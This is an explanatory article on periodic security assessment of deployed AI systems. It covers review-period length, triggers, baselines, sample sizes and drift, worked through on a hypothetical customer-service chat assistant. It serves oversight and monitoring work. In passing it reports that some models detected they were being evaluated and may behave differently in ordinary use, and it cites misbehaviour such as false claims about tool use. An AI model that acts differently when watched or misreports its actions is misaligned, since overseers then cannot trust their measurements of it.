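# Periodic security assessment of deployed AI systems: review periods, baselines and the limits of sampled measurement

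## What is a periodic security assessment of a deployed AI system?

A periodic security assessment is a review that an organisation repeats at intervals to check whether an AI system it already uses is secure. The reviewers compare what happened during a stated span of time, the review period, with a fixed reference, the baseline. They report to whoever decides whether the system keeps running as it is. The main difference from developers' testing before release is that real customers or staff use the system throughout.

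Periodic assessment comes from information security. The US Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002 required assessments of security controls at least once a year. Route Fifty (2011), a news site for state and local officials, described continuous monitoring as having grown out of such periodic reviews. Governments have since extended the practice to AI. In Australia, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 38* requires government agencies to test AI systems periodically after deployment and to have a clear framework for managing any issues.

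*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between "evaluation", "assessment" and "audit", which people use loosely. Evaluation measures or characterises the properties of a system or of the organisation behind it. Verification confirms whether a specific claim is true. An assessment involves either or both, and an audit is an assessment that a qualified party carries out systematically, on evidence, so that others can rely on the result. The paper's proposal covers companies that develop the most capable models, not those that only deploy them, but its definitions apply equally well to a firm whose own staff review its chatbot every quarter.

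### The steps

In a hypothetical case, a company runs a customer-service chat assistant that answers questions and looks up orders, using a language model hosted by an outside supplier. The assistant handles 3 million conversations in a 90-day quarter. At the end of the quarter, reviewers read 6,000 of them, chosen at random from the logs.

They begin with scope, deciding what belongs to the system and which failures matter. The company might include the model, its standing instructions, the link to the order database and the filter that screens replies, and it might look for conversations in which the assistant reveals one customer's details to another. Next the reviewers set the first and last day of the period, here a quarter, and name the events (a new model, a serious incident) that would bring the next assessment forward. Then they choose the baseline, which might be the previous quarter's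 result or a limit set by management. They do this before reading the conversations so that they can't pick whichever comparison makes the system look best.

The next step is to gather evidence, most of which must have been recorded before the assessment begins. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), joint guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in the US and four other countries, recommends logging inputs, outputs, intermediate states and errors. Intermediate states matter most for AI agents, systems that take a series of actions on a user's behalf, because a correct final answer can follow an unsafe step. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) therefore advises organisations to sample trajectories, the step-by-step records of what an agent did, and have domain experts inspect them. If the company logs only the assistant's replies, a reviewer cannot later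 discover that the assistant opened the wrong customer's record before answering correctly.

The reviewers use the evidence to write findings, which cover what they saw, how it compares with the baseline, and how sure they are. Somebody with the authority to act then decides what to do, such as leaving the assistant alone, repairing its configuration, returning to an earlier model or switching off the order look-up.

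Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, describe much the same sequence for monitoring in general: expected behaviour, baselines and acceptable ranges come first, followed by evidence from the running system, analysis and correction. This order has wide support as a convention, but there is little measurement of how many failures it catches. Of the 94 academic and practitioner sources they reviewed, 78 presented a monitoring approach or tool. Of those 78, 45 offered no formal evaluation, 24 reported offline or controlled evaluations, and only nine evaluated the monitoring in live production.

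### Safeguards, behaviour and events

An assessment can examine whether the safeguards exist and operate, how the system behaves, or which security events occurred. A good result on one of these is weak evidence about the others.

Suppose the company's safeguard is a filter that blocks any reply containing another customer's details. To check it, reviewers look at configuration records, confirm that nobody switched the filter off during the quarter, and perhaps send it a few forbidden replies to see whether it blocks them. This is mostly verification, in Brundage and colleagues' terms, because the reviewers are checking a claim the company has made.

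Behaviour means what the assistant produced. A filter could run as designed all quarter and still let a customer's address through whenever the model spelled out the house number in words. Only someone reading the conversations, or a program built to detect spelled-out numbers, would catch this. Reviewing conversations in this way measures how often a given failure occurs.

Events are recorded incidents, such as a customer's complaint that she saw a stranger's order, or a data theft that the security team traced to the chat window. They are recorded only if somebody notices them. Naveed and colleagues describe "silent failures", in which a machine-learning system stays available and returns technically valid responses while its safety or accuracy deteriorates. No software error occurs, so no alarm goes off and the incident log stays empty. Reviewers may also find a failure of behaviour that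 was never recorded as an event, such as a leaked address in a conversation whose recipient didn't notice it.

### A date, a period and continuous monitoring

Assessments also differ in the time they cover. A point-in-time assessment describes the system on one date, while a period assessment covers the time between two dates. A clear example of the difference from accountancy is the SOC 2 reports that many businesses request from their software suppliers.

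The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes the standards for System and Organization Controls (SOC) examinations. In a SOC 2 examination, an independent accountant examines a service provider's controls over security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. *Expanding Service Organization Controls Reporting* (Halterman, 2011), an article in the AICPA's Journal of Accountancy, explains the two types of report. In a type 1 report, the accountant gives an opinion on whether the provider's description of its system matches what exists and whether the controls are suitably designed, meaning that they would meet the criteria if they operated effectively. A type 2 report adds an opinion on whether the controls did operate effectively over a period that the provider's management chooses, and includes the accountant's tests and their results.

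*Comparison of SOC 1®, SOC 2®, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), a table on the US Department of Labor's website, describes the type 2 opinion as covering design and operation "throughout the specified period". The matching phrase for type 1, "as of a specified date", appears only in the column on SOC 1, a related examination of controls relevant to financial reporting.

For a type 1 report, for example, the accountant asks whether the company has a sound procedure for cancelling the accounts of people who leave. For a type 2 report, in an example from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, the accountant takes a sample of the people who left during the agreed period and confirms that the company revoked each one's access and documented it.

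AI products already go through such examinations. ContractPodAI (2024), which sells AI-based contract management software, issued a type 2 report for October 1, 2023 to September 30, 2024, and its management signed the assertion a week after the period ended. The type 2 opinion covers controls, so a customer who wants to know how often the software misreads a contract also needs a measurement of its behaviour.

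Continuous monitoring can still be periodic. In the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary entry for *information security continuous monitoring (ISCM)*, "continuous" means that an organisation assesses its controls and risks often enough to support its security decisions, so a weekly check could qualify for a slow-moving risk. Automated monitoring and periodic human review complement each other. An automatic check can run over all 3,000,000 conversations but detects only what somebody built it to detect, while a person reading 6,000 of them can spot a failure nobody had thought of but misses whatever is in the other 2,994,000. Brundage and colleagues would combine automated monitoring of what changes fast, periodic deep assessment of slower-moving matters such as governance, and reviews triggered by a new release or a serious incident.

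### NIST's map of post-deployment monitoring

NIST AI 800-4, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, March 2026), is the fullest official attempt to organize this field. It defines "post-deployment" as the period after a system goes into at least partial working operation, and "monitoring" as any type of measurement, potentially continuous. It covers only the AI system and the components that interact with it directly, which excludes studies of how widely people adopt AI. Under this definition, a quarterly review of sampled conversations is a form of monitoring. The report lists several open questions, including where monitoring ends and auditing begins, and how often monitoring should take place.

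The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, gathered the material at three workshops in April and May 2025. One had 33 specialists from federal agencies, another had 26 experts from universities, civil society and industry, and the third had 157 participants from NIST's AI Consortium. Over the same period, the center's staff reviewed 87 papers, starting from 23 and finding the rest through citations and participants' suggestions. They drafted a set of categories, with some help from three language models that grouped the paper abstracts, and revised it after criticism from workshop participants. The final set has six categories, and the right-hand column below applies each to the invented assistant.

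| Category | What it measures | What reviewers of the assistant might examine |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Share of order questions with a correct answer |
| Operational | Whether the infrastructure gives consistent service | Outages and slow replies |
| Human factors | Quality and transparency in people's dealings with the system | Whether customers know they are talking to a program |
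| Security | Where the system is open to attack and misuse | Attempts to extract other customers' data |
| Compliance | Adherence to laws, standards and directives | Whether the company keeps chat records longer than the law allows |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide downstream effects, including on human flourishing | Whether some groups of customers fare persistently worse |

A security assessment belongs mainly in the fourth row but usually extends to others, because a filter that stops working is a functionality problem before it becomes a security one. Official bodies also divide the categories differently. Rao and colleagues count openness to misuse under security, whereas the Digital Transformation Agency puts the monitoring of inputs and outputs for misuse under safety and has a separate criterion for security. The scope therefore has to state what the reviewers looked for, because readers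 can't infer it from the word "security" on a cover page.

AI 800-4 is useful as a record of what practitioners found difficult, but it tests none of the methods it mentions, its workshop quotations come from notes, and it covers literature only up to June 2025. Two of the complaints it records concern the steps above. Participants asked whether anyone had established performance baselines at all, and one said it was often unclear what an organisation planned to do after detecting an anomaly.

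### Why the inherited practice fits AI systems badly

Much of what a conventional security review examines doesn't change during the review. If a reviewer checks whether the company closed a former employee's account, a second reviewer will find the same thing. By contrast, Rao and colleagues call AI outputs "typically non-deterministic" and note that an AI agent may produce different results when a user gives it the same task twice. If a tester sends an assistant a hostile message once and it refuses, the same message sent a thousand times might still produce a leak or two. The tester therefore needs to know how often the assistant fails, which a single pass or fail can't show.

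Suppliers also change the models. Workshop participants told NIST that they struggled to keep up with rapid releases from vendors, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. The NSA and its partners advise running a full evaluation before redeploying with a new model version. That advice is sound, but they wrote it for organisations that run externally developed systems on their own premises or in a private cloud, and they expressly exclude those that use AI systems deployed by others. The invented company is close to the excluded case. Its supplier hosts the model and may replace it mid-quarter. If the supplier does so, the 3,000,000 conversations record the behaviour of two different systems. A change over time in a system's behaviour, or in what people use it for, is called drift, and it can happen without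 any announcement.

An AI system's inputs are also harder to test. A tester can work through the ways of filling in an order form's few fields wrongly, but a chat window accepts any text in any language, including text written to defeat the filter. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* assumes that users will bring cases that no test suite anticipated, and recommends giving them a channel for reporting failures. Live conversations may also show behavior that test prompts miss. Researchers have found that some models detected that they were being evaluated, and those models may behave differently in ordinary use.

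### From population to upper bound

The reviewers want frequencies but can't read everything, so they need some terms from statistics. The population is all the activity they want to make a claim about, here the quarter's 3,000,000 conversations. The sampling frame is the set of records they can draw from. Ideally the two are the same. If a logging fault erased the records of one average day, about 33,000 conversations would be in the population but not in the frame, and the reviewers couldn't recover them by reading the remaining records more carefully.

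The reviewers draw a sample of 6,000 conversations from the frame, or one in every 500. A grader, either a person or another model, decides whether each one shows the failure in question. The sample rate is the number of conversations that show the failure divided by the number read. The company cares about the rate in the population, which statisticians call prevalence, and the sample rate only estimates it. Another 6,000 conversations from the same quarter would probably have given a slightly different rate.

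The upper bound is the highest prevalence still compatible with the sample at a stated level of confidence, usually 95 per cent. If the true prevalence were above the bound, a random sample of this size would contain this few failures less than one time in twenty. The bound is always higher than the sample rate unless every conversation in the sample is a failure, and it is above zero even when the reviewers find no failures.

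## How long should a review period be, and what should end it early?

The customer-service company reviews its assistant every 90 days, but no general rule requires this. The main US catalogue of security controls lets each organisation set the interval. Choosing the interval is harder for an AI system than for a conventional one, because a longer period gives reviewers more to read but also makes it more likely that the system changed partway through.

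### Intervals in force and in use

NIST's Special Publication 800-53 catalogues numbered controls that US federal agencies apply to their systems. FedRAMP's *Assessment, Authorization, and Monitoring* reproduces the three most relevant to timing. Under CA-2, an organisation assesses its controls at an "organization-defined assessment frequency". Under CA-7, it sets one frequency for monitoring and another for assessing whether the controls are effective. CA-8 does not set the interval between penetration tests, in which testers attack the system with permission. NIST's commentary on CA-7, reprinted in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-7*, adds that different types of control may need different frequencies.

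FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, certifies cloud services for use by US agencies. It used to set many of the values that NIST leaves blank. FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* explains that the programme has removed most of those values and expects providers to set their own, because it wants them to compete on quality instead of simply choosing the maximum it supplied. The concern is reasonable, since providers can easily all settle on the longest interval allowed.

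FedRAMP still fixes a few intervals. Under its *Collaborative Continuous Monitoring* (2026), a provider must report every three months to the agencies that use its service. Each report must cover the entire time since the previous one and either list reportable incidents or attest that none occurred. *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) requires an outside assessment at least once a year for services in Class C, one of four classes that replace the old low, moderate and high impact levels. FedRAMP sets the same interval for Class B.

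The three-month rule is still being phased in. Since 4 July 2026 it has applied to providers seeking a first certificate under 20x, the newer of FedRAMP's two schemes. Providers that already hold a 20x certificate must comply from 1 January 2027. Those certified under the older scheme, Rev5, must comply from 2 April 2027, with a grace period until 1 October.

These rules cover cloud services in general, so a provider could comply without measuring how often a model misbehaves. Researchers who study AI systems directly have chosen shorter periods. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, covers one month. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) measured misbehaviour by one ChatGPT model over two weeks.

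| Source | Activity | Interval or period |
|---|---|---|
| NIST CA-2 | Assessing controls | The organisation decides |
| NIST CA-7 | Monitoring, and assessing whether controls are effective | The organisation decides a frequency for each |
| NIST CA-8 | Penetration testing | The organisation decides |
| FedRAMP | Provider's report to agencies | Every 3 months, covering all the time since the last report |
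| FedRAMP, Classes B and C | Independent assessment | At least once a year |
| METR | Voluntary outside assessment of four AI developers | 16 February to 16 March 2026; next run tentatively late 2026 |
| Williams and colleagues | Measuring a new model's misbehaviour in use | Days 7 to 21 after release |

FedRAMP's rule sets a three-month interval but includes no calculation to support it. A company choosing its own interval has to work out how a longer or shorter one would affect its findings.

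### What a longer period gains and loses

Suppose the assistant reveals a stranger's details in one conversation in 2,000. The reviewers read one conversation in 500, however long the review period is, and they recognise every leak they read. The table shows what they could expect.

| Period | Conversations | Read | Leaks expected among those read | Chance of reading no leak at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
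| 7 days | 233,000 | 467 | 0.2 | 79% |
| 30 days | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 90 days | 3,000,000 | 6,000 | 3 | 5% |
| 365 days | 12,170,000 | 24,300 | 12 | Under 0.001% |

A weekly review would usually find nothing, although the assistant leaks details in more than 100 conversations a week. A quarterly review would miss the leaks about one time in twenty.

Longer review periods catch rarer failures only because they give reviewers time to read more conversations. If the company read 6,000 conversations every week, its weekly review would be as likely to catch the leak as the quarterly one, but it would take about 13 times the work.

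A longer period captures variety that a larger sample from a shorter period cannot. A review of one week in May, for example, contains no conversations about Christmas returns. Some effects also take time to appear. Rao and colleagues report that participants in NIST workshops thought some kinds of performance needed long-term tracking, and the literature they reviewed includes gradual deterioration and changes in users' preferences among the things a short observation window can miss.

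However, findings arrive late. If the leak begins on the first day of the quarter, it affects about 1,500 conversations before the quarter ends, and the reviewers still have to read and report.

A long period is also more likely to mix model versions. In Williams and colleagues' ChatGPT samples, conversations with GPT-5 run from 7 August to 11 November 2025, those with GPT-5.1 from 12 November to 9 December, and those with GPT-5.2 from 11 December to 31 January 2026. A review of October to December 2025 would have pooled all three models.

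### Variation within a single deployment

Williams and colleagues found that the rate of misbehaviour can change a good deal even when the model stays the same, so running each review period from one model release to the next does not ensure a steady rate.

They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including hateful content and false claims about the use of tools. A second model graded the last reply in each conversation. For this comparison they used about 200,000 conversations from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They left out GPT-5.4 because its data didn't span a comparable part of its deployment. They calculated a rate for each week, dropped weeks with fewer than half the median number of conversations, and expressed every difference as the larger rate divided by the smaller, so a rise from 10 to 20 cases per 100,000 replies and a fall from 20 to 10 both count as a factor of two.

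The median variation in misbehaviour rates was greater while a single model was in use than when OpenAI replaced it with the next. Above the 75th percentile the relationship reversed, so the largest changes came with a new model. Those changes were uneven across kinds of misbehaviour. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, hateful content rose from 11.4 to 38.0 cases per 100,000 replies, while unsafe help with self-harm fell only from 5.6 to 5.5.

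OpenAI updated the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before every conversation, and made other adjustments while these models were in use. The comparison can't separate the effects of those changes from the effects of changes in what people asked, so it doesn't prove that user behaviour alone drives the rates, and Williams and colleagues don't claim that it does.

Some of the weekly variation is also due to chance. Spread evenly over 14 weeks, 200,000 GPT-5 conversations come to about 14,000 a week. At GPT-5's overall rates, that would yield four or five cases of harassment a week and, on average, less than one case of unsafe help with self-harm. The count for a category that rare can double or fall to zero from one week to the next without any change in the system. The sample came only from consumer ChatGPT, so a company whose customers mostly ask about parcels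 may see steadier rates.

Despite these doubts, the finding is a good reason to show weekly or monthly figures inside a quarterly report, because a single quarterly rate could hide a bad fortnight. The reversal at the top is a reason not to pool conversations from before and after a change of model, since the largest jumps occurred when the model changed.

Williams and colleagues faced a similar choice when choosing past conversations to predict a new model's behaviour. They used traffic from a long period, which covers more kinds of use and is less affected by the season, but later concluded that the most recent traffic might have worked better.

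### Changes that should end or split a period

A trigger is an event that calls for reassessment before the scheduled date. Watching for such events is already part of NIST's control on risk monitoring. As reproduced in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, the control includes "change monitoring", which covers changes to a system and to the environment in which it operates. The table shows how this applies to the assistant.

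| Trigger | Example | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The supplier replaces the language model | Close the period, or split it at the switch |
| Prompt | New standing instructions let the assistant discuss refunds | Split if the edit could affect a failure under review; otherwise record the date |
| Tool | The assistant gains the power to change delivery addresses | Assess the new power before launch, then start a new period |
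| Data source | The order database begins to include phone numbers | Check what could now leak, and split at the change |
| User group | The company opens the assistant to business customers | Report the new group separately |
| Incident | A customer sees a stranger's order | Investigate at once and bring the assessment forward |

Not every change should end a review period early, or the company would never finish one. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), which applies to cloud services, separates routine recurring changes from adaptive and transformative ones, and requires a new assessment when a provider wants to move to a different certification class. In definitions FedRAMP circulated in 2025, an adaptive change adjusts existing parts of a service, while a transformative one adds, replaces or removes something.

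Those categories carry over to AI only in part. Replacing the model is plainly transformative, but a one-sentence edit to the standing instructions looks adaptive at most and might still alter thousands of replies a day. Reviewers should ask whether a change could plausibly affect the failure they are counting, however small it looks. A quick test on a few hundred stored questions, before and after the edit, would help them decide.

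The wording of some claims implies what should end a review period early. METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, which argued that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 or any less capable Anthropic model. METR did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion. The limit on its scope is still useful, because a more capable model falls outside the argument from its first day in use, whenever the next report is due.

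Incidents need more care than the other triggers because stopping the count on the day of an incident distorts the failure rate. A period that ends because something went wrong always contains at least one failure, and the sooner that failure came, the higher the measured rate. Incidents still call for a fast response, and FedRAMP sets much shorter deadlines for incident updates than for its quarterly reports. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), providers must send these updates at intervals that range from three hours to one business day. The company can investigate immediately and still let the measurement run to its planned end, unless it repairs or withdraws the assistant, in which case the period ends with that change.

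Triggers also work only if somebody knows about the change, and the supplier may not announce a new model. A contract requiring notice would help, as would recording the model's version with every conversation if the supplier provides it.

### Splitting the quarter

Suppose the supplier replaces the model at the end of day 60. The old model handled 2,000,000 conversations and the new one 1,000,000, so a random sample of 6,000 contains about 4,000 from the old model and 2,000 from the new one. Suppose too that the old model leaked details in one of every 2,000 conversations and the new one leaks them in one of every 500.

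The reviewers would expect two leaks in the first group and four in the second, for a total of six in 6,000, or one in 1,000. This pooled rate correctly describes what customers experienced over the quarter, but it doesn't describe either model. It is badly misleading for the decision about next quarter, because the model still in use leaks at twice that rate.

Splitting makes the rate for each part less certain, because each rests on fewer conversations. If the replacement had come on day 85, only about 330 of the 6,000 conversations would involve the new model, and the reviewers would probably find no leak among them. They could then draw extra conversations from the last five days, if they calculate the two rates separately or weight them properly when combining them. Or they could close the old period on day 85 and carry the last five days into the next one.

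Splitting the review period makes most sense when the change could affect the failure in question, the logs record which version handled each conversation, and both parts contain enough conversations to be worth reporting. The logs matter because suppliers often introduce a model gradually. If a tenth of customers get the new model on Monday and everyone has it by Friday, no single date separates the two versions, and the reviewers have to sort conversations by version.

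If a system changes often in small ways, splitting the review period at each change would leave pieces too small to use. The company would do better to keep the period whole, list the changes with their dates, and split only for a new model, tool or data source. It should write that rule down before anyone sees the results. Otherwise a manager could choose a split that assigns the worst week to a version the company has already retired. After each split, the old baseline may also no longer fit.

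### Declaring the dates: METR and OpenAI

METR's pilot shows how an outside assessor can state the period its review covers. The public report gives the assessment window, 16 February to 16 March 2026, above the summary. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and each gave METR access to its most capable internal models at the time, along with non-public information about how the company used and monitored them.

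METR's assessment covers companies instead of single models, and is designed to be repeated periodically, regardless of public releases. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR calls this approach much more promising for risks from misaligned AI than the current standard of assessing one model when its developer releases it. The approach suits these risks because developers use models internally before releasing them, and an assessment tied to release could miss that period altogether.

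METR's conclusions apply to the review window, but not all of its evidence dates from then, because it also drew on system cards, which are developers' own reports on their models, and on other published work. The public report came out in May, about two months after the window closed, so a developer could have been using a stronger model by then.

METR's pilot let participants withdraw silently at any point before they approved the release of their non-public information, which makes comparisons over time less reliable. If the next report covers a different set of companies, readers may not be able to tell whether a missing company declined to take part or withdrew after seeing how the assessment was likely to turn out. METR acknowledges that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

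Williams and colleagues declared their window more formally, registering in advance that they would measure GPT-5.4 Thinking from the seventh to the 21st day after release. This gave them about 700,000 conversations from 12 to 26 March 2026. They later revised their predictions but kept the window, and nobody on the team inspected the outcomes until 21 April, so they couldn't choose whichever fortnight best matched their forecast. Skipping the first week may have avoided some unusual traffic from people trying out a new model, but the result doesn't describe that week.

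### Continuous monitoring or periodic review?

One could argue that a company should monitor its system continuously instead of using fixed review periods, because deployed systems change quickly. OpenAI's study sampled four successive models in under eight months, and rates changed within deployments as well as between them. A quarterly reviewer learns about a bad week long after it ends. Known dates also let a developer prepare, so one that expects an assessor in February can behave better that month. Such preparation is less of a problem for the customer-service company, whose reviewers sample logs from the whole quarter, than for an assessment that covers one month a year.

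The most obvious objection to continuous monitoring is its cost. Participants in NIST's workshops told Rao and colleagues that some organisations may avoid monitoring because of the expense, and singled out long agent tasks and human reviewers as costly. An assessment like METR's can hardly run every day, because it needs access to internal models and weeks of expert attention. Advocates can answer that automated checks cost little per conversation, which is true for failures that somebody has already learned to detect.

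Frequent checks also produce more false alarms. Suppose the company compares every week's leak rate with a fixed limit, using a test that raises a false alarm one week in twenty. Over the 13 weeks of a quarter, it has about a 49 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. Staff who investigate several of those may stop taking the alarms seriously. Statistical methods that allow for repeated looks at the data require stronger evidence before raising an alarm, so real problems take longer to confirm. A single comparison at the end of the quarter avoids the problem of repeated testing but delays the detection of leaks.

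"Continuous" monitoring can also shrink to whatever is easiest to automate. FedRAMP has largely replaced the term with "ongoing certification" because, it explains, most people involved had come to equate continuous monitoring with vulnerability scans. In a preview of its 2026 rules, FedRAMP described replacing monthly submissions full of documents with shared quarterly reports. It also extended the detection of weaknesses well beyond the old monthly scan. These changes suggest that reporting and detection needn't share a timetable.

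The same separation works for the assistant. Reviewers could read 467 conversations each week instead of all 6,000 after the quarter ends. If one conversation in 2,000 contains a leak, they would have a 21 per cent chance of finding a case each week, so they would find a leak that begins on the first day after about five weeks on average. Under the quarterly schedule, it would take at least 90 days. The total amount of reading is the same, and reviewers can still combine the weekly samples into one rate at the end of the quarter. They should investigate if they find a single leak in week three, but wait until the quarter is complete to estimate how common leaks are.

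For a system like this one, I think assessors should collect data continuously, read it weekly and report on it quarterly, and should be able to end the review period early if one of a set of named changes occurs.

No study has yet tested that arrangement against the alternatives. A system that can move money or delete records would justify a shorter review period than one that answers questions about parcels.

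Rao and colleagues leave open several questions about frequency, including whether "continuous" really means continuous and whether reviews should follow the calendar, events or both. Some workshop participants also wanted agreed thresholds, so that a large enough departure from the baseline would automatically prompt a review. Another question in the literature is when to stop, for instance once an organisation has withdrawn a model. In the assistant's case, withdrawing the old model on day 60 doesn't undo any leaks in its 2,000,000 conversations. The company may still need to find and notify the customers affected, so its reviewers have reason to finish reading that part of the sample.

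## What is the system compared with, and when must that baseline be reset?

Reviewers who find six leaks in 6,000 conversations need a point of comparison before they can call that result good or bad. Security staff, statisticians and managers each call a different thing "the baseline", so "no deviation from baseline" could mean that the filter is switched on, or that the leak rate is no higher than it was in spring.

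### Five kinds of baseline

In government security work, a baseline is usually a required set of safeguards. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) contains three security baselines, for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems, and one privacy baseline. NIST describes them as a starting point for each organisation to tailor to its needs. Checking the assistant against such a baseline shows which safeguards are missing, but not how often an existing safeguard lets a leak through.

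"Baseline" can also mean a recorded configuration. Control CM-2, reproduced in FedRAMP's *Configuration Management (CM)*, requires an organisation to document the system's current configuration. The organisation must update the record at intervals it chooses, in circumstances it defines, and whenever it installs or upgrades a component. The assistant's record would include the model version, the standing instructions and the filter settings. Comparing the live system with this record reveals an unauthorised edit, but not a change on the supplier's servers or in what customers ask.

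A third kind of baseline is a measured distribution of behaviour. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, run one prompt many times under the same settings, each time in a fresh session. They group replies that mean the same thing and record the share in each group. Those shares are the baseline for later runs. The method needs only the replies, so the company can use it on a model that its supplier hosts. It covers only the prompts somebody thought to include. The paper's experiments used 50 or 100 runs per prompt, which would rarely reveal a one-in-a-thousand failure.

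The previous quarter's rate comes from real customers' conversations, so it reflects requests that no tester imagined. But if that quarter was bad, an equally bad result this quarter will look normal.

An acceptance threshold is a limit that management sets, such as one leak in 1,000 conversations. It shows whether a result is tolerable, but not whether the system has got worse while staying within the limit. Leaks could rise tenfold, from one in 20,000 conversations to one in 2,000, and the assistant would still pass.

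Reviewers can go wrong by updating all of these baselines in the same way. NIST's commentary on CM-2, reprinted in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CM-2*, calls for new baselines as systems change over time. This suits a configuration record, which has to match the current settings. But if the company replaced its behavioural baseline just as readily, it would accept each small deterioration as normal.

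### Last quarter or the first quarter?

Garcia-Lorite and Merino give two formulas for tracking a model over time. In both, D is a distance between two distributions of the model's replies. The distribution in period t is p_t, the one in the period before is p_t-1, and the original is p_0. D(p_t, p_t-1) measures how far behaviour has moved since the last period, and D(p_t, p_0) measures how far it has moved since the start. They do not recommend either.

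One of their choices for D is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares:

D(p, q) = ½ Σ |p_i − q_i|

Suppose the company sends the assistant 100 copies of a test message in which a customer asks about an order without giving its number. At launch, the assistant asked for the number 90 times, passed the customer to a human 8 times, and looked up an order without checking 2 times. This quarter the counts are 80, 12 and 8. The differences are 10, 4 and 6 percentage points, and the distance is half their sum, or 0.10, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no outcome in common). The distance measures only the size of the change, so to judge whether the change is harmful, the reviewers have to look at the dangerous outcome, looking up an order without checking, which rose from 2 to 8.

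Measures of the overall distance between two output distributions are poor at detecting changes in rare failures. If the only outcomes are "leak" and "no leak", the total variation distance equals the difference between the two leak rates, so if the leak rate doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, the distance is only 0.001. For failures like this, reviewers should compare the rates directly and express the change as a ratio.

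Whether the baseline is last quarter or the first quarter matters most when security deteriorates gradually. Suppose the leak rate rises by 20% every quarter, and the company's alarm goes off at any rise of 50% or more.

| Quarter | True leak rate | Rise since the previous quarter | Multiple of the original rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting quarter | 0.100% | – | 1.00 |
| First after | 0.120% | 20% | 1.20 |
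| Second after | 0.144% | 20% | 1.44 |
| Third after | 0.173% | 20% | 1.73 |
| Fourth after | 0.207% | 20% | 2.07 |

If the alarm compares each quarter with the one before, it never goes off. After four quarters, the leak rate is 2.07 times the original, and the assistant leaks in about 6,200 conversations a quarter instead of 3,000. If the alarm compared each quarter with the starting quarter, it would go off three quarters after the start.

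A fixed origin also has drawbacks. If the rate jumps once and then stays level, every later quarter shows the same deviation from the origin, and only the quarter-to-quarter comparison shows when the jump happened. An origin also becomes less useful over time. One set in a quiet spring may be a poor guide to December, so a company with seasonal customers might add a comparison with the same quarter a year earlier. Reviewers should report the change since last quarter and the change since the origin side by side, which takes no extra work once they have the counts.

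### How many conversations does a comparison need?

The reviewers see only the number of leaks in each sample, not the true rates. In a sample of 6,000, the rates in the table would produce about 6, 7, 9, 10 and 12 leaks on average, and chance would move each count up or down. Even if the true rate stayed at 0.1%, about 27% of quarterly counts would be at least 50% higher than the count before, so the 50% alarm would often go off without any real change if it were applied to raw counts.

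Suppose the reviewers find six leaks in one quarter's 6,000 conversations and twelve in the next quarter's 6,000. If the rate hadn't changed, each of the 18 leaks would be equally likely to fall in either quarter, and a split at least as uneven as twelve to six, in either direction, would happen about 24% of the time. That is a two-sided p-value of 0.24, and by convention a difference is called significant only at 0.05 or less. After a quarter with six leaks, the reviewers would need to find at least 17 in the next to meet that standard.

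The assistant may still be less safe than before. Six and twelve are the counts reviewers would expect if the rate had doubled from 0.1% to 0.2%. The sample is too small to distinguish a doubling from chance.

The standard approximation for the sample needed in each period is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the old and new rates. The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance standard and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real. To detect a doubling from 0.1% to 0.2%, the company would need to read about 23,500 conversations a quarter, nearly four times the 6,000 it reads now. With 6,000, its chance of detecting the doubling is below 30%. Detecting a single 20% rise from 0.1% would take about 431,000 conversations a quarter, or one in seven of those the assistant handles.

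The company could pool four quarters and compare whole years, with 24,000 conversations in each, but it would then learn of a doubling very late. It could also have a model grade many more conversations and correct for the model's mistakes. If it does neither, its report should state the smallest change the sample could reliably detect, which for a single quarter is a rise to somewhat more than three times the original rate. Otherwise, a reader who sees only "no significant change" would probably assume that the sample could detect much smaller changes.

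### Users, model or grader?

Once reviewers establish that the leak rate has moved, they need to know why. Rao and colleagues list detecting drift as one of the challenges practitioners face. The rate can drift for several unrelated reasons.

The users may have changed. If a trick for extracting addresses spreads on social media, leaks will rise even though the assistant responds to any given message as before. The model or another part of the system, such as the standing instructions, may have changed. Or the grader may have changed, for instance if somebody rewrote its instructions to count a street name without a house number as a leak.

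An experiment by Garcia-Lorite and Merino shows how much the grader can affect a model's score. They asked Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to classify a borrower who earned €60,000 a year and owed €24,000 a year in debt payments. The right answer under the rules in the prompt was medium risk. With one version of the question, some replies opened with "High risk" but gave the right answer further down. A grader who counted only the first answer would mark those replies wrong, while one who read to the end would mark every reply to that version correct.

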